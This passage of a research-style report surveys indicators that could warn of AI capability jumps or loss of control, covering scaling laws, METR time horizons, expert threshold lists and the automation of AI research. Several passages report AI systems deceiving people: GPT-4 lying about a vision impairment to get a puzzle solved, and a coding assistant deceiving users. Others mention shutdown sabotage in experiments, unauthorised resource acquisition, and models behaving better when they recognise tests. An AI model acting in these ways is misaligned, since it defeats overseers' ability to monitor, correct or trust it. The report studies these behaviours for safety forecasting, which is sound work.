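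A clean test result is not very reassuring either, since the model may have behaved better because it recognised the test. The institute therefore recommends continuous monitoring after deployment as well as testing before it.

Other expert groups have been more willing to judge the present danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, finds growing evidence that AI systems can undermine human control, but judges that they are not yet capable enough to cause loss of control. It attributes this judgement to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the two should not count as separate opinions. The earlier report lists abilities that could make loss of control possible, such as deception and the ability of a system to copy itself and adapt. Because a system that can deceive may rarely do so, the Singapore document asks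 researchers to study how often systems use such abilities, and why. It also points out that people could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system, which no list of model behaviours would reveal in advance.

### Signals of how fast AI is advancing

Sarma and colleagues' study for RAND focuses more on how fast AI is progressing than on how particular models misbehave. They drew their indicators from the literature on forecasting advanced AI. By their own account, three language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting, while people directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The indicators are therefore closer to a checked summary of published views than to a pooled judgement by experts who each weighed the evidence, though this doesn't make them wrong.

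The study recommends watching five areas, each of which bears on a question that divides forecasters.

| Area | What to monitor | Disputed question |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Scores on tests designed to defeat memorisation | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning? |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI does, and its part in finding new research directions | Could AI greatly speed up its own development? |
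| Economic usefulness | Productivity, and how deeply firms adopt AI after first trials | How long do new abilities take to change the economy? |
| Investment in computing power | Cost of training runs, and whether larger runs still bring better models | Are larger training runs giving diminishing returns? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | When does theoretical knowledge become practical ability? |

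This arrangement helps people learn from a disagreement. Suppose one forecaster expects progress to slow because larger training runs will soon stop producing better models, and another expects it to continue. If they agree beforehand to watch the results of the next few large runs, one of them will have to change her mind. They may still disagree about dates, since they would learn whether progress is slowing but not how long it will take to reach a given level.

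The readings go out of date quickly. The study's table puts leading models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but another chapter reports that one model had scored roughly 85% on it by 20 February 2026.

A second table in the study rates six signals by robustness, which a note under the table explains as consistency and independence, not accuracy in predicting dates. The table gives high ratings to computing power, capital investment and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. It gives a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Predictions of specific dates and forecasts of economic impact receive low ratings.

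Computing power has risen steadily for years, which makes it a very consistent signal. But its rise can't distinguish years with a capability jump from years without one, because it occurred in both.

Even the claim that the three highly rated signals are independent is open to doubt. Investors' money buys the computing power, and some of the forecasts come from models whose main input is trends in computing power, so one underlying change could move all three. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to err in the same direction.

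### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for identifying advances that would make several others possible, which tracking many measures of progress doesn't show. The title refers to the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air. Cremer and Whittlestone were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts for dates, because the answers don't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds.

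In their method, experts first choose a target event and name the milestones that lead to it. They then draw a graph showing which milestones depend on which. Finally, they pick out as canaries the milestones that many others depend on.

For example, suppose the event is an AI system that can carry out a research project alone. The experts might judge that planning over several weeks, learning from failed experiments and keeping track of a large program all require reliable long-term memory, while only interpreting results requires the ability to read charts. Memory would then be the better canary, because it supports three milestones and chart reading supports one. If a company announced a great improvement in memory, the experts would expect progress on all three.

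Cremer and Whittlestone support the idea with examples of abilities that arrived in sequence. Musical communication may have been a precursor to grammar in human evolution. In AI, many-layered networks and stochastic gradient descent, a method for adjusting a model in small steps, arguably enabled the unexpectedly fast progress in image and speech recognition. However, mathematicians published the basis of that method in 1951, about sixty years before the breakthrough in image recognition, which shows that a milestone can be essential to an event but give almost no indication of when it will happen.

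The graph can also mislead people if the experts leave out a route, as the Israeli checklist did in 1973. If AI developers could build a research system without long-term memory, perhaps by having it write and reread detailed notes, analysts waiting for the canary would get no warning.

*Artificial Canaries* describes the method as a prototype and illustrates it with language models that could undermine democracy and with progress towards machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), reported results from an initial implementation. Someone would still have to test the graphs by checking whether the milestones arrived in the order shown and whether progress sped up more after a canary than at other times.

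### Signs that AI is automating AI research

A two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries produced the most precise definitions. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants broadly agreed on two thresholds and on the safety measures AI companies should have in place before reaching them.

A company crosses Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is a comparison. If the company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers, it has crossed the threshold. This definition is clear, but nobody can read the answer off a chart, because no company will carry out either experiment. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest three signs that a company can observe:

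- how much code its agents write by themselves
- how far agents can do tasks that would take human researchers weeks
- how helpful technical staff find the agents

A company crosses Threshold Two when AI agents could quickly improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic levels, for example within a year. The agents would need to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

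For this threshold, Clymer and colleagues add three indicators: how fast algorithms improve, how much agents help staff in controlled trials, and how fast AI progresses on tests of dangerous capabilities. They decline to propose a specific metric. They think developers might notice that self-improvement had stopped but could not be confident that a gentle upward trend would continue. Forecasting such changes, they argue, needs several kinds of evidence that are hard to specify in advance. They also accept that Threshold Two may never be crossed.

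They thought that increasing automation was unlikely to surprise developers. That is reasonable, because developers can see their own agents at work. Governments see less of this work. When the paper appeared in April 2025, the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track models that companies used internally.

Clymer and colleagues also write that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, which may be longer than the warning the indicators give. They projected that agents might complete week-long software engineering tasks by early 2027, which was then less than two years away. A company that waited for its agents to reach that level before starting work on security could finish too late, even if the indicator worked perfectly.

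### Whether an indicator should trigger action automatically

Experts disagree about what should happen when an indicator appears. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) worry about systems that combine great ability with agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and an understanding of their own strategic position. Because testing for those traits is expensive and intrusive, they propose nine simpler signs that regulators could use to decide which systems to test. These include the computing power, data and time used in training, the amount of human supervision, and whether the system behaves as its operators expect. They give no numerical limits or lead times, and they didn't test the signs on past systems.

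Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic tripwires because the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, experts will disagree about what crossing it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that can't be fully foreseen. Yet in the same study they recommend "explicit triggers for reassessment" and insist that these be concrete. Their examples include the automation of more than half of AI research and a system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks.

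These two pieces of advice are compatible, because the recommended triggers start a review without fixing the response in advance. But a review can end in a decision to do nothing, and the same people can then move the threshold. Sarma and colleagues also object to tripwires because past milestones did not change policy dramatically. A supporter of tripwires could use the same history to argue that officials ignore milestones unless they have committed to a response beforehand.

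Whether an indicator should trigger a response automatically probably depends on the cost of the response. Under the cost-loss rule, regulators can reasonably make a closer examination automatic, because it costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. An automatic ban on a model would need a much more reliable indicator, and no one has measured the false-alarm rate of any of these lists. AI companies' own safety policies, which tie stronger safeguards to particular dangerous capabilities, fall somewhere between an examination and a ban.

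A trigger also has to be measurable. "More than half of AI research" could refer to lines of code, tasks, working hours or the value of the results. If agents wrote 80% of a company's code while people still chose every experiment, its managers could argue either that the threshold had been crossed or that it hadn't. Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem by calling their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", meant to help researchers and policymakers agree on what to prepare for. This description reflects the uncertainty but leaves open who should act and when.

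### The indicators sorted by warning horizon

Who can see an indicator matters as much as how early it appears. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments track AI research, deployed systems and the harm these cause, partly as an early-warning system. They expected governments to examine what any customer could buy and did not ask for privileged access to companies. This monitoring could follow published research for years before it led to a product, but it would miss a model that a company used only internally. More recently, Clymer and colleagues have called for governments to be able to see the risks of internal models, and Sarma and colleagues have called for trusted access to advanced systems before deployment.

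The next table sorts the main indicators into the three warning horizons. The lists don't use these horizons, so each placement is an inference from how the indicator works. "Tested" means someone has checked how often the indicator came before the event and how often it gave a false alarm.

| Horizon | Indicator | Proposed by | Observable by whom | Stated lead time | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
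| Long | Investment and computing power | Sarma and colleagues; Matteucci and colleagues | Outsiders, from company accounts and estimates | None | No, rated for robustness only |
| Long | Forecasts moving to earlier dates | Sarma and colleagues | Anyone | None | No, rated for robustness only |
| Long | A milestone that many others depend on | Cremer and Whittlestone | Researchers, once someone publishes it | None | No, prototype |
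| Intermediate | Share of AI research that AI does | Sarma and colleagues; Clymer and colleagues | Developers | None | No |
| Intermediate | Length of task that agents can finish | Sarma and colleagues; Clymer and colleagues | Developers, and outside testers with access | None | No |
| Intermediate | Loss-of-control behaviour in experiments | Institute for Security and Technology | Researchers | None | No, examples only |
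| Short | High scores on tests of cyber or biological abilities | Sarma and colleagues | Developers and official testers | None | No |
| Short | Similar incidents in several deployments | Institute for Security and Technology | Developers and customers, and the public if they report them | None | No, examples only |
| Short | Unauthorised resource acquisition | Institute for Security and Technology | Developers, from network and access records | None | No |

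The placements are uncertain. Researchers could find deceptive behaviour in a laboratory years before it caused trouble, or in a model due for release the following week. The last sign in the table could also leave almost no time to respond. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, warns that an AI agent could acquire resources in hours. A company that reviewed its access records weekly could miss the whole episode.

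Outsiders can see the long-range signs fairly well, but these are the least closely tied to any one model. Outsiders depend on developers for most of the later signs. Unless companies shared their internal data, a government that relied on public evidence would therefore have its clearest view early on, when it knew least about what was coming.

The lead-time column is empty partly because of how records are kept, and the institute's own cases are enough to start filling it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had outside researchers test the model, which told a worker it had hired online that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. The coding assistant's deception in real use came in 2025, about two years after that well-known laboratory finding, and is itself a well-known incident. Shutdown sabotage appeared in experiments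 in 2025, and the institute had listed no case of it in real use by February 2026, so that interval was still open. Two intervals, one of them unfinished, can't support a forecast, and people may have missed earlier incidents. But if the institute recorded both dates for each of its seven indicators, and tracked laboratory findings that no incident followed, it could eventually estimate how much warning a Level 1 finding gives.

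## Whether trends in compute, benchmarks and research automation predict capability jumps

The expert lists seldom give lead times, but some of the quantities on them have been tracked for long enough to test. Researchers have estimated the computing power (or "compute") behind hundreds of models, and they have years of dated benchmark scores. An analyst can extend a trend as it stood on a past date and compare the projection with the models that companies later released.

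Extending the trend in a measure can't predict a jump in that measure, because a jump is a departure from the trend. But faster growth in an input such as compute could be a warning sign if it came before faster growth in capability.

### Scaling laws

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model using examples, ratings and practice problems. The standard measure of progress in pre-training is the loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions improve.

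A scaling law relates the loss to the resources used. A common form is

L(C) = c + aC^(−b)

where C is the compute, c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a simpler version without c and found that b was about 0.05. On that estimate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

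These laws can be very accurate. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selected set of programming problems. But on one test of reasoning about bets, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, and GPT-4 abruptly reversed that trend.

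A model's loss is easier to predict than a particular ability because the loss averages over a vast number of words, most of them ordinary, while the ability may depend on very few of them. We could know that the next model's loss will be 11% lower and still not know whether the model will be able to find a serious flaw in a bank's software.

Averages over many benchmarks are somewhat more predictable than single abilities. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, estimated how benchmark scores rise with compute, using eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months of 2024. The models were released close enough together that their training methods differed little, so the estimate roughly isolates the effect of compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, matched or beat the scores predicted by extending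 this relationship.

### The large training run that never came

If larger training runs produce better models, an unusually large run could be a sign of a coming capability jump. Before GPT-5, each new generation of GPT used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed a pre-training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to continue this pattern, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

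OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without a record training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 was the first model to reach 150 on Epoch AI's capability index, so an analyst waiting for a record run would have missed the advance.

The seriousness of this miss depends on the target event. GPT-5 crossed a threshold, but many people who tried it did not see a jump. The forecaster Wildeford described in *GPT-5* a consensus among testers he trusted that the model was an incremental improvement. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no real difference in his work.

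GPT-4.5 had already been something of a false alarm. It was a very large model, and its benchmark scores fitted the trend in compute, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Other companies had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

Epoch AI reports that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over two and a half years. But most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

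The main reason was a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to train models to reason step by step, which made extra post-training unusually effective. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a company could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that would have cost about $200 million to pre-train would cost only $20 million, with $2 million spent on post-training in either case.

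A broader measure of compute that included experiments would have misled people less. Epoch AI found that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. But such spending rises in most years, whether or not capabilities jump.

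Epoch AI also gave a reason to expect the old relationship to return. By one estimate, companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training compute started at a hundredth of the pre-training budget, it would match that budget after eight months, and further growth would then require much larger training runs overall. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. An indicator can apparently stop working for a year or two when developers find a better use for their money, then start working again.

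### What came before the jump of September 2024

The new reasoning methods reached the public on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o1-preview scored 135.9, which was 5.9 points above the best score in June, 130.0. In that time, the best score would have risen by 1.8 points at the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, or by 3.5 points at the later rate of about 15.

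The o1-preview model scored roughly four points above the trend people could have known about at the time, but only 2.4 points above the trend Epoch AI fitted afterwards. The first gap looks like a jump, but it is doubtful whether the second is one, because the error range for a single model's score can be several points wide.

A record of training compute would have given no warning of this. News reports and published research did better.

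| Public sign | Time before release | How people read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paper on training a model to check each step of a mathematical solution, May 2023 | 15 months | OpenAI presented it as a way to reduce errors and make models safer |
| Reuters report that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve some school-level mathematics, November 2023 | Almost 10 months | Some expected a breakthrough, while Yann LeCun of Meta dismissed most of the discussion as nonsense |
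| Reuters report on a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly Q*, July 2024 | 2 months | Reuters could not establish how close it was to release |
| Report by *The Information* that OpenAI hoped to launch Strawberry in the autumn, August 2024 | About 2 weeks | A product launch was probably near |

In hindsight, the signs became steadily more specific, and a reader could have used the last two to guess the date fairly well. LeCun also guessed correctly that Q* was an attempt to make models plan. But none of the reports gave a usable estimate of how much better the new model would be. A reader in July 2024 had good reason to expect a new kind of model from OpenAI, but much less reason to expect a four-point jump.

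Like the histories of surprise attacks, the list leaves out false alarms. For example, many people expected OpenAI to release GPT-5 as early as November 2023, almost two years before it did.

### The dispute over abrupt abilities

If abilities appear without warning as models grow, trends in test scores will not help much in predicting them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the smaller models' results would not predict it. In one example, small versions of GPT-3 almost always failed at three-digit addition, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

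Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent jumps in capability often come from how a test is scored. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with the same independent probability. As that probability rises steadily, the average number of correct digits also rises steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays low at first and then climbs steeply, because it is the fifth power of the probability.

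| Chance of getting each digit right | Average share of digits right | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1% |
| 60% | 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% |

The model improves steadily in the second column and seems to leap in the third. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the abrupt rise mostly turned into a smooth one. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, neither of which gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing similarly strict scores.

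This is a strong argument against the claim that something sudden must happen inside the model. It is less reassuring about danger, because partly correct attempts often achieve nothing outside tests too. A ten-step computer attack usually fails if one step is wrong, so a small improvement can make it succeed. Testers should therefore track a score that rises early, such as the number of steps completed, while the success rate is still near zero.

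Attempts to predict capability jumps have had mixed results. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. In some cases they could then predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Companies have sometimes increased compute a hundredfold between generations, which is far beyond that range.

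Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined published results and found that performance on specific tasks followed a simple, predictable pattern only 39% of the time, and that small changes to an experiment could change the pattern. For most tasks, then, a smooth curve fitted to small models is a poor basis for a warning that gives a date for large ones.

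### A rise from 0.5% to 63%

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules, produced one of the fastest rises on record. People can solve all the puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. All three figures come from comparable conditions. (GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, so that figure doesn't show further progress over time.)

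The March score was so close to zero that it was almost no help in predicting when scores would start to rise. By July progress was clearly fast, but the next large gain was only six weeks away.

Here too, whether progress appears to speed up depends on the scale. Progress in percentage points was about three times as fast after July as before, but the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew at a nearly constant rate, close to tripling each month. Extrapolating the March-to-July trend in odds would have predicted a score of about 66% for early September, close to the actual 62.7%.

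This is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it. There are only three readings, from two companies, and a tiny change in the first score would change the slope. The odds scale also looks good partly because it fits results already known.

### METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything. METR's time horizon was an attempt to measure progress over a longer period. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took skilled people anywhere from one second to about 30 hours. They then had 13 AI models released since 2019 attempt the tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

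chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, a fairly typical slope at the time, the model should complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

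METR (2026) explains that the horizon refers to the human labour a model can replace. People often mistake it for the length of time a model can work alone, but models usually finish much faster than people. The human times come from people new to the task. In a small trial on METR's own software, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

### Testing the trend on a later model

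Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. When they fitted the trend to 2024 models alone, they got a doubling time of 104 days, but they trusted that figure much less because it depended on so few models.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, 273 days later. Using an enlarged set of 228 tasks, METR (2026) put the first at 60 minutes and the second at 320, with an interval of 170 to 729. The forecast for the later model is

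60 × 2^(273/D)

where D is the doubling time in days. The last column gives the date on which each trend would have reached 320 minutes.

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Forecast for November 2025 | Date it reaches 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 146 minutes | July 2026 |
| 104 days | Models from 2024 | 370 minutes | Early November 2025 |
| 89 days | Models from 2024 to 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 | About 510 minutes | September 2025 |
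| Actual | | 320 minutes | 24 November 2025 |

The long-run trend was almost eight months late. The 2024 trend was about three weeks early, even though it came with a warning that extending it would not be robust. METR fitted the third trend after measuring Claude Opus 4.5, so it is not a real forecast. It still overshoots, because a line fitted to many models needn't pass exactly through either of these two.

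Whether the long-run trend failed depends on which set of tasks is used. On the original set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289, with an interval of 110 to 1,268. The forecast for Opus 4.5 would have been 137 minutes, which is inside that interval. On the enlarged set, the forecast falls just outside the interval. The original set had so few long tasks that it could hardly have proved the forecast wrong.

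METR then found that its software had been making every model's curve slightly too shallow, which raised the horizons of the strongest models. METR (2026) corrected this in March 2026, lowering recent results by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon would be about 256 minutes, or 1.75 times the long-run forecast instead of 2.2 times. An analyst who had defined a jump as twice that forecast would then have had to withdraw the claim that one had occurred.

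### Why short and long forecasts fail differently

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but METR found that this fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that were already public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Most of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks that the model did unusually well.

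Other choices matter almost as much. In one check, METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though this improved its record. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures had made the curve slope more gently, which raised its predicted success on long tasks. Errors in the human completion times could lower the result by perhaps another 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

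Claude Opus 4.6 came about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5. In that time, a trend that doubles every 89 days rises by about 77% and one that doubles every 212 days rises by about 27%, which leaves the faster trend 1.4 times as high as the slower one. Leaving out the public tasks changes Claude Opus 4.6's score by more than that, a factor of nearly 1.7. The measurement is therefore too noisy to identify the right trend from one quarter's results or to reliably detect a jump over so short a period.

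The slope matters more for long forecasts. The next table shows when the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of human work, if each trend continued from Claude Opus 4.6.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 212 days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 hours 59 minutes (all tasks) | January 2027 | April 2028 |
| 7 hours 11 minutes (private tasks only) | March 2027 | September 2028 |

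The choice of slope moves the forecast date by 15 to 18 months, compared with two to five months for the choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a doubling time twice as long would have delayed their month-long milestone by 4.8 years, while halving every measured horizon would have delayed it by only 0.6 years. An analyst with a poor measure of today's models can still make a reasonable long-range forecast, but only if she knows whether the pace will change, as it often does in a capability jump.

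### Whether the growth is real

Part of the growth in AI time horizons may come from the scale used to measure them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. For AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

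This is close to Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about scores. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so its successors crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024. The trend in those years therefore probably exaggerates how fast models were improving. The objection doesn't apply to the rise from 60 to 320 minutes, because difficulty above 30 minutes increases roughly as METR assumed.

METR then ran short of tasks long enough to test newer models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By early 2026, METR (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the indicator stopped working just as horizons reached the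 lengths that worried people most.

In November, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

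Sceptics think that the horizon exaggerates progress in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compared extensions of METR's trend with OpenAI's figures on tasks its own staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of those tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extensions implied. This is a serious challenge because most people want to predict real use. But staff may hand over harder or vaguer tasks as models improve, which would hold down the measured length.

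Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem in 2025 by rating tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or changing conditions. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on less messy ones. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16, and the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. So their result doesn't show whether models improve as fast on work as messy as research.

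### AI research done by AI

The main intermediate-range indicator is the share of AI research that AI systems do. Sarma and colleagues argue that leading companies are best placed to track it, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

Whether more automation leads to a jump depends on whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose a company's models took 12 months to double in ability, and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each further doubling also takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, the next one will take 9.6 months and the one after that 7.7, and progress will keep accelerating. If it takes 1.8 times as much work, the next doubling will take 14.4 months, and progress will slow down. AI does a growing share of the research in both cases, so that share alone can't show which one is happening.

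By Anthropic's own measurements, the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. At that point, the company had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

METR reached a stronger conclusion after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in its 5 November report that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

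This is good evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, since the interval is well above 1. The cause of the speedup is harder to check. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks redacted, along with some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk. The bottleneck analysis would help outsiders judge whether the feedback is strong enough to continue.

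The automation index would have been a late warning of this acceleration. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, but four months later Claude still led under 1% of the work, probably because AI sped up research as an assistant well before it led projects. METR found that people using AI as an assistant accounted for much of the gain. A better early indicator might measure how much faster researchers work with AI than without it.

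Staff opinion is a poor substitute for such a measure. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but overall progress was less than twice as fast. Some of the gap may be real, because experiments still take time and compute however quickly people write code. But a forecast of overall progress based on the employees' figure would have overestimated the speedup by a factor of six.

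In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues predicted that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. The acceleration at Anthropic apparently began when the best public models had horizons of only a few hours, so some of the effect came earlier than predicted. The rise in work led by Claude fits the prediction better, since it came in the months when horizons passed 16 hours.

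Clymer and colleagues argued that growing automation may not surprise developers, but the acceleration at Anthropic surprised some well-informed outsiders. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's published estimates had risen to at least 1.5 times and then to about 1.7 times in the weeks before METR's report.

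Outsiders were at a disadvantage because the clearest evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. From the public models alone, they could reasonably argue that capabilities had stepped up once, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models made that explanation much harder to defend. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, but the public learned of the results only in November, 13 months after the acceleration began.

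## How forecasts of AI milestones have scored

Some of the outsiders who were surprised by the acceleration at Anthropic had made numerical forecasts. Since 2021, researchers have collected such forecasts more systematically, by asking groups of people for dated, numerical predictions about AI and comparing them with the results. Forecasters can weigh news, research papers and trends, so in principle they could anticipate a jump that would not show up in a trend line.

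### The first benchmark forecasts

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. About 60 to 70 forecasters predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The table shows the first year.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
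|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school, college and professional exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought 90% likely to contain the result. If the forecasters had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of two or more such misses in four forecasts would have been about 5%.

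In 2021, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. On 30 June 2022, Google published a score of 50.3% from its Minerva model, which nearly matched the 2025 forecast three years early. The previous record was about 7%, so the 12.7% forecast would have looked too high a day earlier.

In July 2022, after this surprise, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters' median for MMLU that July was 72.5%, again much too low.

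Steinhardt made his MATH forecast partly by listing improvements researchers could make and guessing how much each would add. He expected only some of them to happen, but most did. He also forgot that developers would train larger models on more data. His two forecasts are too few to prove the method, but they show that someone who had just seen a jump could produce a sensible range for the following year.

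### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

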